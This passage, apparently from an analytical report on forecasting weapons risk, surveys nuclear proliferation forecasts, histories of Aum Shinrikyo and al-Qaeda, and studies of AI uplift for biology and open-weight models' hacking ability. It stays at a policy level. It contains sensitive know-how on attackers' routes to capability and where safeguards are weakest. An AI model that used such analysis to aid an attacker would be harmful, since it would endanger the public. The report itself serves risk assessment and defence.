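The market had other advantages. Its participants chose which questions to trade on, while analysts usually write about what they are assigned. The researchers also used the market price from the day a reader answered, which could be months after the report was finished. A fairer test would have analysts and market participants give numerical answers to the same questions on the same day.

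### Current forecasts of new nuclear states

*Will a new nuclear-armed state emerge before 2030?* (NMorrison, 2023) is a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. In late November 2025, the 61 people who had answered put the chance at 55%. Forecasters on a related question gave an 80% chance that the world would have at least ten nuclear-armed states at some point before 2035.

These numbers are high by historical standards, which suggests the Metaculus forecasters expected the spread to speed up. If states kept acquiring the bomb at the average pace since 1945, the chance of at least one more state acquiring it between that date and 2030 would be about 40%. At the pace since 1991, counting Pakistan and North Korea, it would be about 21%.

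Their answers to different questions were slightly inconsistent. When 42 people forecast the number of nuclear states in 2030, they gave 50% to nine, the present number, 31% to ten and 9% to eleven. That leaves at most a 50% chance of more than nine, slightly below the 55% forecast for a new nuclear state. The gap most likely arose because different people answered each question, and five points is a small difference for crowds of this size. A current nuclear state could also disarm and offset a new one, but forecasters on another question gave disarmament only a 1% chance by 2035.

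*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 29 October 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network. The median expert gave Iran a 25% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons by 2030.

The two forecasts are compatible, but only if other countries pose a considerable risk. If Iran has a 25% chance, the other candidates together would need a 40% chance of producing at least one nuclear state to bring the total to 55%. Eight countries with independent 6% chances would nearly reach that. The Metaculus forecasters may instead have rated Iran's chances higher than the experts had, because Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites between the two dates.

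Both forecasts came before the attacks of February 2026, the death of Ali Khamenei and most of the dispute over the missing uranium, so neither is an estimate of the current risk. The survey also included very few experts from the Middle East, which is a particular weakness for a question about Iran.

Experts and superforecasters in the survey disagreed most clearly about nuclear war. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The median estimates for a violent conflict between Russia and NATO were 5% among experts and 1.8% among superforecasters. In a 2022 tournament that Williams and colleagues describe, experts gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least a tenth by 2030, compared with 0.5% for superforecasters.

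Experts are sometimes less alarmed than non-experts. In 1997, proliferation experts gave an average probability of 5% that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years, while the generalists gave 13%. In the 2024 survey, a sample of the American public put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 10%, twice the experts' figure.

Past accuracy doesn't show whether the experts or the superforecasters are more trustworthy. The proliferation experts of 1988 and 1997 beat generalists who hadn't been selected for forecasting skill, and superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that resolved within months or a few years. Both groups' answers to the new questions are informed opinion until those questions resolve.

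Even then, the results may not show who was right. A forecast of 55% will get a Brier score of about 0.30 if no new nuclear state emerges before 2030 and about 0.20 if one does. Neither score would prove that 55% was a good or bad estimate. The disagreement over nuclear catastrophe is even harder to judge. If no catastrophe occurs by 2045, the experts' 5% will score 0.0025 and the superforecasters' 1% will score 0.0001, both nearly perfect.

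If the catastrophe happens, the Brier scores will be 0.90 and 0.98, a small difference for two forecasts that differed fivefold. A logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would separate them more clearly, at 3.0 and 4.6. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for rare disasters because it heavily penalizes forecasters who treat them as almost impossible.

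## Terrorist groups and biological or chemical weapons

Tetlock and colleagues had their nuclear forecasters treat all the world's terrorist groups as a single candidate. Listing the groups separately would have been close to impossible, because there are thousands of them, many last only a few years, and any group that does acquire a weapon may not exist yet.

False alarms are much more common for groups than for states because there are so many more candidates. Suppose that 2,000 groups are active and two of them will obtain a weapon this decade that could kill hundreds of people. An indicator that catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag about 202 groups, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. With 40 states, about a third of the same indicator's alarms were correct. Even if it wrongly flagged only 1% of the other groups, about 8% of its alarms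 would be correct.

Groups also leave fewer traces than states. Satellites can photograph a state's uranium enrichment plant, but a group can work in a rented house with equipment that universities and food companies also buy. Its leaders may announce what they want, as Osama bin Laden did in 1998 when he called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. But a declaration is weak evidence of what a group will do, because many extremists have talked about poison or disease and then used guns and bombs, which are cheaper and more reliable.

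### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that Shoko Asahara founded in the 1980s, made the most ambitious known attempt by a group to acquire biological and chemical weapons. It had roughly 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, and it recruited chemists, physicists and doctors. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites estimates that the sect was worth $500 million to $2 billion and spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, adjusted for inflation. He also cites estimates that Iraq spent $80 million on its biological weapons programme and South Africa $30 million. Aum's figure covers chemical and other weapons too, but its budget was still on the scale of a small state's weapons programme.

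Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons before chemical ones. In 1990, after all its candidates lost in a parliamentary election, members tried to spread botulinum toxin from vehicles. In 1993 they released anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo, and neighbours complained about the smell. Nobody is known to have died in either attempt. Scientists later found that the anthrax was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

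The sect had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a case against it, and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995 five members released sarin on Tokyo subway trains. At least 13 people died and thousands sought treatment. Many more could have died, but the sarin was impure and the method of release crude. A month later, Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb made from fertiliser.

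The Japanese police had some warning. After the Matsumoto attack, they focused their investigation on a local man who had reported it and whose wife was among the victims. Later that year, tests of soil near Aum's compound found traces left by sarin production, and a national newspaper reported the discovery on 1 January 1995. The police still did not raid the compound for almost three months. Separate regional forces held different parts of the evidence, Japanese law did not yet ban making sarin, and officers were wary of appearing to persecute a religion. They planned a raid for 22 March, but the sect expected it and attacked the subway two days earlier, hoping to disrupt it.

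Foreign intelligence agencies also missed the threat from Aum Shinrikyo. CIA officials told the US Senate later in 1995 that they had not been following the group. Terrorism analysts were mostly watching political movements and their state sponsors, so they overlooked a wealthy sect that ran a yoga school. Aum would have ranked near the top of any list of groups scored by money and scientific staff, but nobody had thought to include it.

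Researchers draw opposite lessons from this history. Sceptics point out that Aum had tens of millions of dollars, trained scientists and years with little police interference, yet killed fewer people than one man with a truck. Others reply that Aum made avoidable mistakes. Asahara chose people for their loyalty, rushed them and punished doubt, which makes it hard for laboratory staff to discover that their product doesn't work. A better-run group might not repeat those errors. The record so far supports the sceptics more, but their case rests largely on one organisation.

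### Al-Qaeda and the anthrax letters

Al-Qaeda's programme was smaller and started later. In an April 1999 memorandum, found by a journalist on a computer in Kabul after the Taliban fell, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies repeatedly said such weapons were easy to make. Public warnings may therefore have contributed to al-Qaeda's intent to acquire them.

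Al-Qaeda budgeted a few thousand dollars for its first chemical and biological project. It then recruited a Pakistani government microbiologist to look for equipment and cultures. In 2001 Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with an American science degree, worked on anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar, but he is not known to have obtained a lethal strain. The American invasion that autumn ended the work. Money was probably not the main obstacle, since Righetti cites estimates that al-Qaeda had an income of about $30 million a year and spent $900,000 on the attacks of 11 September 2001, both in inflation-adjusted dollars.

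The Silberman–Robb commission, which criticised the exaggerated estimates of Iraq's weapons, also found that al-Qaeda's biological work was more advanced than American intelligence agencies had believed before the war in Afghanistan. The same agencies made both errors at about the same time, so a general tendency to exaggerate can't explain both. A more likely explanation is that analysts had spent a decade studying Iraq and had little information about the few rooms in Kandahar where al-Qaeda did this work.

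Someone outside Aum and al-Qaeda carried out the deadliest biological attack of that period, posting letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators in autumn 2001. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI blamed Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before he could be tried. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the skills and access that both groups had spent years trying to acquire.

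Specialists call much of this skill tacit knowledge. As in nuclear programmes, people mostly gain it by working beside someone experienced. Righetti interviewed experts who said that no single technical obstacle stops every attempt. An attacker needs the right material, laboratory skill and a way to avoid notice for months, and a failure in any of these can end the project. Terrorist groups also have to hide from the police, which cuts them off from people who could correct their mistakes.

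### What the incident databases show

The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. The physician Derrick Tin and colleagues searched it for biological attacks between 1970 and 2019 and found 33, or about one attack in 6,000. These attacks killed nine people and injured 806. Most of the injuries came from one case in 1984, when followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella and made 751 people ill.

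That database covers attacks, so it omits groups that wanted a weapon and gave up. Another Maryland project, POICN, also records plots, attempts to obtain material and possession. The American scholar W. Seth Carus compiled a similar catalogue of biological cases since 1900. Most of his cases were threats or hoaxes, and only a handful of terrorist groups had both obtained an agent and used it. Chemical attacks are more common. Insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs in 2006 and 2007, and international investigators found that Islamic State used sulphur mustard in Syria in 2015.

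These counts are uncertain. Health officials first blamed the Oregon outbreak on food handlers, and investigators confirmed that it was an attack only about a year later, after Rajneesh accused members of his commune. Other small attacks may have passed for ordinary outbreaks. Failed projects are even easier to miss, because the people involved have good reason to keep quiet. Some alleged plots also turn out to have involved little more than talk or a few castor beans. It is therefore hard to estimate what share of groups succeed after trying, because the number of successes is uncertain and the number of attempts is much more uncertain.

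The databases contain no cases of the attacks that governments fear most. No terrorist biological attack is known to have killed as many as 100 people. Estimates of the probability of an attack that kills 100,000 must therefore come from judgement or from models that combine guesses about each step.

### Two forecasts that have expired

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, asked 132 specialists for the probability of four kinds of attack anywhere in the world within five and ten years. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports answers from 85 of them. Lugar defined the biological and chemical attacks as major terrorist attacks with numerous fatalities, and the radiological attack as a "dirty bomb" that affected a large part of a city.

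Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, re-examined the survey and found that none of these attacks had happened. The group's forecasts can therefore be given Brier scores:

| Attack | Median, 5 years | Average, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
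| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 40% |
| **Brier score** | 0.026 | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.111 |

Someone who had answered 0% to every question would have received a perfect score of zero, but there were too few questions to show that 0% was the right estimate. The averages scored worse than the medians because a few respondents gave very high estimates, including at least one who was certain of a major biological attack within ten years. The chemical score also depends on whether the chlorine bombs in Iraq count as major chemical attacks, since they killed many people, but mostly through the explosion.

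Lugar wrote that the risk of at least one of the four attacks was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. He warned that nobody could calculate this by combining the separate risks, because they were not independent. Yet combining the medians as if they were independent gives 48% and 67%, close to his figures. If the same conditions made all four attacks more likely, the combined risk should have been lower than this.

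Even with the four median risks treated as independent, the survey's five-year estimates implied a 52% chance that none of the attacks would happen by 2010. A 2009 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk misread these estimates when it suggested that 2010 would have to be very gruesome for them to prove valid. The ten-year forecasts fared worse, since they implied about a 33% chance of no attack, but an outcome with that probability hardly refutes them.

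The same specialists also overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons to states. Their median forecast was two new nuclear states within five years, four within ten and six within 20. There was one, North Korea, and it counts as new only if its entry is dated to its 2006 test. Only five of the 83 who answered expected no new nuclear state in the first five years.

Lugar said that his survey was not a scientific poll. He chose people whose opinions he valued, and he wanted to draw attention to a danger he had worked on for years. Booker and colleagues found that most later writers ignored his caution. They also found unusually many answers between 50% and 59%, which may partly reflect people's habit of saying "fifty-fifty" when they don't know. An appendix to their work from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) quotes one writer who reported the worldwide odds as the odds of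 an attack on the United States, then used them to discuss how much the country should spend on defence.

In December 2008, a commission set up by Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent forecast that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted decisively and urgently. It thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. No such attack took place. Reading "more likely than not" as 51% gives a Brier score of 0.26, and any higher probability would score worse.

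In January 2010 the commission gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. By its own account, then, decisive action had not happened in the area that worried it most, which weakens the defense that governments did act. The forecast's wording could also cover an ordinary bomb, which US criminal law counts as a weapon of mass destruction. Prosecutors charged one of the Boston Marathon bombers with using such a weapon in April 2013. But the commission plainly meant something much deadlier, and on that reading its forecast failed.

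### What quiet years can show

The political scientist John Mueller collects similar failed warnings in a Cato Institute chapter on nuclear alarmism. In 2003 John Negroponte, the US ambassador to the United Nations, saw "a high probability" that al-Qaeda would attempt an attack with a weapon of mass destruction within two years. The political scientist Graham Allison warned in 1995 of nuclear terrorism against American targets before the decade ended, unless governments took determined action. In 2004 he judged that a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States was more likely than not within ten years. Allison also answered Lugar's survey and served on the Graham–Talent commission, so these warnings are not fully independent of one another.

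Mueller argues that terrorists have shown little interest in nuclear weapons and made even less progress towards getting them, perhaps because they realised how unlikely they were to succeed. They would have to obtain nuclear material, build a device, move it and set it off, and any accomplice could betray them. He also describes the harm done by alarm, above all the Iraq war, which killed well over 100,000 people.

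His reasoning applies only partly to biology. No group can make its own weapons-grade uranium, so a would-be nuclear terrorist depends on a state's stocks. Biological materials are found in more places, and microbes can multiply. The argument about cost is also much stronger against invading a country than against cheap precautions, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA.

Those who take the danger seriously say that quiet years can't disprove the risk of a rare catastrophe, and they are right about the arithmetic. If an event has not happened in *n* years, its yearly probability is below roughly 3/*n*, with about 95% confidence. No terrorist biological attack has killed 100 people in the 56 years since 1970. At that confidence level, this rules out a steady risk above about 5% a year, but any lower risk remains possible.

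Suppose an optimist puts the yearly risk of an attack at 0.03% and a pessimist puts it at 0.3%. The chance of 56 years without an attack is 98% if the optimist is right and 85% if the pessimist is. An observer who first thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the optimist only a 54% chance. Those 56 years are strong evidence against predictions of an attack within a few years, but very weak evidence against a yearly risk of a few tenths of a percent.

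But an estimate that almost no experience could change is not much use to a government either, because an estimate ten times smaller would also fit that experience. Evidence about the steps towards an attack is more informative. Aum's failures, unlike another year without an attack, provide evidence about how hard the laboratory work is. Researchers can also test some of the steps directly, and artificial intelligence is a strong reason to do so.

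### How AI enters the estimates

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain biology and help to solve problems in experiments. The worry is that they could give terrorists the guidance that an experienced colleague would have given Aum's biologists. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much such a tool raises a user's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other resources such as a search engine. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described early studies of uplift as nascent and often speculative, but better evidence has appeared since then.

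In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. When asked to suppose that AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong, the median expert put the risk in 2028 at 1.5%.

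Most participants expected that to happen after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. The experts' answers therefore implied a 2028 risk closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%.

Later forecasters did not draw that conclusion. The median forecast from another panel the institute surveyed after August 2025 was still 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The panels had different members, and some of the second panel may not have known about o3's result. Still, forecasters seem to have given the test less weight once an AI had passed it.

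The experts also gave a 1.25% risk if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. That is lower than the 1.5% they gave for a good score on a written test, even though being able to make the virus brings a person much closer to an attack. The difference is small and the medians are uncertain, but the answers suggest that the experts had a general sense that AI would raise the risk several times over and could say little about which ability would raise it.

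They were more optimistic about safeguards. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, their median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with two measures in place, which would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. AI companies would keep their most capable models closed and harden them against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The estimate assumes that the measures work and that major economies adopt them. Freely downloadable models would weaken the first measure.

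### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory rather than relying on expert estimates. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, each person tried to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus, with no instructions from the staff. The researchers who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

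Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI users did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but that gap also fell just short of statistical significance. AI users generally got further through the intermediate steps. The AI models often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and materials to use, and novices could not always tell. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

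So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the share who finished from about 7% to 12%. A pooled analysis of all the tasks, planned after the trial, estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The result is good evidence against a huge benefit but little evidence for or against a moderate one.

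The models used in the trial are now more than a year old, and users have had more practice since. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. The trial was easier than a real project because it supplied the materials and split the work into separate tasks. However, the participants were students paid by the hour who had eight weeks, and an attacker might have more time and motivation.

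AI helps novices much more with computer-based tasks than with hands-on work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that allowed the comparison. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them. The two studies fit the older view that tacit knowledge is a barrier, since AI gave novices a great deal of knowledge but much less hands-on skill.

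### The forecasters who predicted the trial

The trial also produced forecasts that could be scored within months, which is rare in this field. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
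|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, whereas Tetlock and colleagues found that nuclear experts beat generalists. Perhaps people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it was to learn. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

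Together with the earlier survey, these results show that experts underestimated AI in one respect and overestimated it in another. They expected AI to need at least five more years to match virologists on a written test, but it did so within months. AI also barely helped novices in the laboratory, where experts had expected it to help a great deal. An official who adjusted all expert warnings about AI and biology in the same direction would have made one of these errors worse.

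After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. On average, they thought a fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker also needs the will, a plan and some luck.

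### From skill to risk

Righetti, who was also a senior author of the laboratory trial, tries to calculate that last step. He considers only attacks in which one to five people cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. His model multiplies the number of people who could make a virus by the share who would try in a given year, the share whom nobody stops, and the chance that the virus spreads.

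He assumes that about 150,000 biologists with doctorates have relevant laboratory training and that 20% of them, or 30,000, could make a virus without AI. He assumes that 1% of about 20 million science and engineering graduates, or 200,000, could too. He thinks the biologists are ten times as likely to try, with 0.3 attempts per million biologists a year, so they account for more attempts despite their smaller number. This agrees with the history of the anthrax letters.

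He then supposes that AI raises the share of graduates who are capable from 1% to 11% and doubles their willingness to try. The number of capable graduates rises to 2.2 million, and their expected attempts rise from about one every 170 years to one every eight, including any that police or technical failures would stop. In the full model, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

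Doubling the share of people who would try doubles the estimated risk, but nobody can measure that share because there have been so few attempts. Righetti's range for the scenario with AI is 0.15% to 13% a year. The model is most useful for finding where two people disagree, since each can change one assumption and see how much the result changes.

Righetti treats a rise of ten percentage points in the share of graduates who can make a virus as dangerous. The laboratory trial found no rise, but the upper end of its margin of error was a success rate about 2.6 times that of the internet group, which would be roughly 17%, a gain of just over ten points. So even for the models of mid-2025, the trial can't quite rule out an effect of that size, although its tasks were simpler than making influenza.

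### What the companies have concluded

AI companies set thresholds in advance for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Righetti calculates that his scenario would cause about $100 billion in expected harm a year, which matches OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

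Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's safety tests, describes a trial with biologists with doctorates. Those who used the model averaged 0.64 on an exercise in planning a biological catastrophe, and those who had only the internet averaged 0.37. No plan was fully workable. The company found that the model clearly helped experts with planning, although a few months earlier Hong and colleagues had reported no clear benefit for novices doing laboratory work.

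These findings are compatible because they concern different people, tasks and models. For forecasting, what they leave untested matters more than either result. By Righetti's figures, trained biologists are the people most likely to attempt an attack today, but nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of how much AI helps them in a laboratory. Companies may reasonably add safeguards before such a trial exists, since waiting could be harmful, but those safeguards are not evidence that an attack has become likely.

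Surveys that define the danger more broadly produce much higher estimates. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of harm. The experts' average estimate was a more than 10% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years, even with practical safeguards. A yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to about 1.5% over the same period. However, the survey counts $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe, and a cyberattack could cause that without killing anyone. The estimate is also an average, which a few very high answers can pull up, as happened in Lugar's survey. Quoting it as the chance of a biological attack would repeat the mistake later writers made with Lugar's figure.

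## Which countries, companies and groups will have dangerous AI

An attacker can get hold of an AI model in several ways. A company or state can train a frontier model, one of the most capable in the world at the time. Or it can wait and match an older frontier model for much less money. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters. People can also rent access to somebody else's model, copy its behaviour or steal it. Different actors are candidates for each route, so a forecaster has to watch different things for each.

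| Route | Who can take it | What a forecaster can watch |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | A few very rich companies, or a state that backs one | Chip purchases, power supply, spending, senior researchers |
| Match an older model later | Smaller companies, many states, eventually universities | Falling training costs, published methods, chip stocks |
| Download an open-weight model | Anyone with suitable hardware or a rented server | New releases and their test results |
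| Rent access | Anyone with an account, including a false one | Customer records and suspicious use |
| Copy or steal a model | Rival developers, intelligence services, insiders | Floods of automated queries, security breaches |

Training a frontier model resembles a nuclear programme more than other routes to dangerous AI do, because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a large power supply, which outsiders can often see. A group that downloads a model onto its own machines leaves almost nothing to observe.

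Even when outsiders can see a data centre, they can't tell from it what its owner intends. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, examines how easily one state could tell another's civilian AI from its military AI. The main inputs are data, algorithms and compute (chips and the computing work they do). All three serve both purposes, though Hickey thinks compute offers the best chance of telling the two apart. Chips that run climate models can also run simulations for war planners, and a language model that answers customers can also sort intelligence reports. No amount of compute makes a civilian explanation implausible the way enriching uranium to 60% does.

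### Falling costs help the leaders too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how an ability can spread to more and more actors without the leaders losing their advantage. Their model has two steps, because money buys compute and compute buys performance:

performance = *a*(*h*(investment))

Here *h* converts dollars into computing operations, and *a* converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, because newer chips do more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

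Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of the falling cost of AI performance. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, including for the biggest spenders. In their example, a large investor reaches a dangerous ability first, a mid-sized company follows, and an individual gets there last. By then, the large investor's models are much better still.

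Forecasters can therefore look for new dangerous capabilities at a handful of large developers first, and expect them to reach others later. But a leader's advantage protects other people only if a better model can defend against a worse one, for example by finding flaws in software before attackers do. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work in biology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

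The gap between leaders and followers can also change. When programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, the leaders had almost nothing left to improve, so everyone else could catch up. But leaders have since raised their spending much faster than other developers. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. The leaders have also stopped publishing many of their methods. Some dangerous tools may never require a large budget. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. A government that watched only the largest data centres could therefore miss a specialised biological model.

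### How soon a small budget is enough

If the cost of matching a model falls by a constant factor each year, the waiting time is:

years = ln(original cost / budget) / ln(yearly factor)

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the formula gives these waits:

| Cost falls each year by a factor of | $10 million budget | $1 million budget | $100,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
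| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |

Researchers have published estimates close to each of these rates. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language models halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their range of five to 14 months for the halving time corresponds to yearly factors between 1.8 and 5.3. In later work that combined many benchmarks, Ho estimated a factor of about six a year. In late 2025 Aaron Scher compared old models with newer ones that matched their performance, and got factors from about 16 to 60 a year.

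These estimates partly measure different things. A developer that catches up may have trained its model on the outputs of a stronger one, and a comparison of old and new models counts the benefit as a gain in efficiency. The high rates may therefore be right for a company that can train on the leaders' outputs but far too high for other companies. The estimates also leave out cheaper hardware. Pilz and colleagues report that the performance of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years. At that rate, a threefold yearly fall in compute would become a 4.2-fold yearly fall in cost, and the wait for the cost to reach $1 million would shrink from 4.2 years to 3.2.

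The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model allows a rough check on how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that V3, released in December 2024, was trained with about a sixth of the compute of the original GPT-4, released 21 months earlier. V3 also scores higher for overall capability, so the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, compared with $100 million for GPT-4, which implies that the cost fell by a factor of about five a year.

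The comparison in dollars is less reliable than the one in compute. DeepSeek's figure leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips, and the consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. An inexperienced team with $1 million for a single training run would probably fail. The formula is best read as an estimate of the earliest date at which a skilled developer could match the model.

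### Months behind, by several measures

Most actors will never need the million dollars, because some developers release capable models for free. Epoch AI measures how far these open-weight models trail the best closed models, which users can access only through the developer. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's previous analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

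Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the older model is "not significantly better", meaning that the open-weight model beats it in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark results. This test makes the lag look shorter, especially when scores are noisy. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the lag rose to six months.

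The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models' hacking ability directly. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reports that these models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The testers used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The main simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

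The best open-weight model in those tests was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it too, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, compared it with older models on a commercial index of benchmarks. The results for this one model differ by a factor of about two:

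| Source | What it measured | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

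GLM-5.2 was furthest behind on the long simulated attacks, which resemble a real operation more closely than the other tests do. AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because there are fewer simulations than short tasks. A model may also get stuck in a simulation because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

Forecasters are already using measured lags to make predictions that can be scored. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind and could soon have similar abilities. Counting from April, that lag would mean open models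 reach those abilities between September and November 2026.

In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a stronger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was about to become open-weight. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well behind the leading American models, reaching step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leaders and 11 for GLM-5.2. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. That gap makes GLM-5.3 comparable to the leading models from around the April jump if it is counted from October, but to models from before the jump if it is counted from GLM-5.3's summer release. Strait's forecast was therefore close but had not clearly come true.

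### Why the lag in danger may be different

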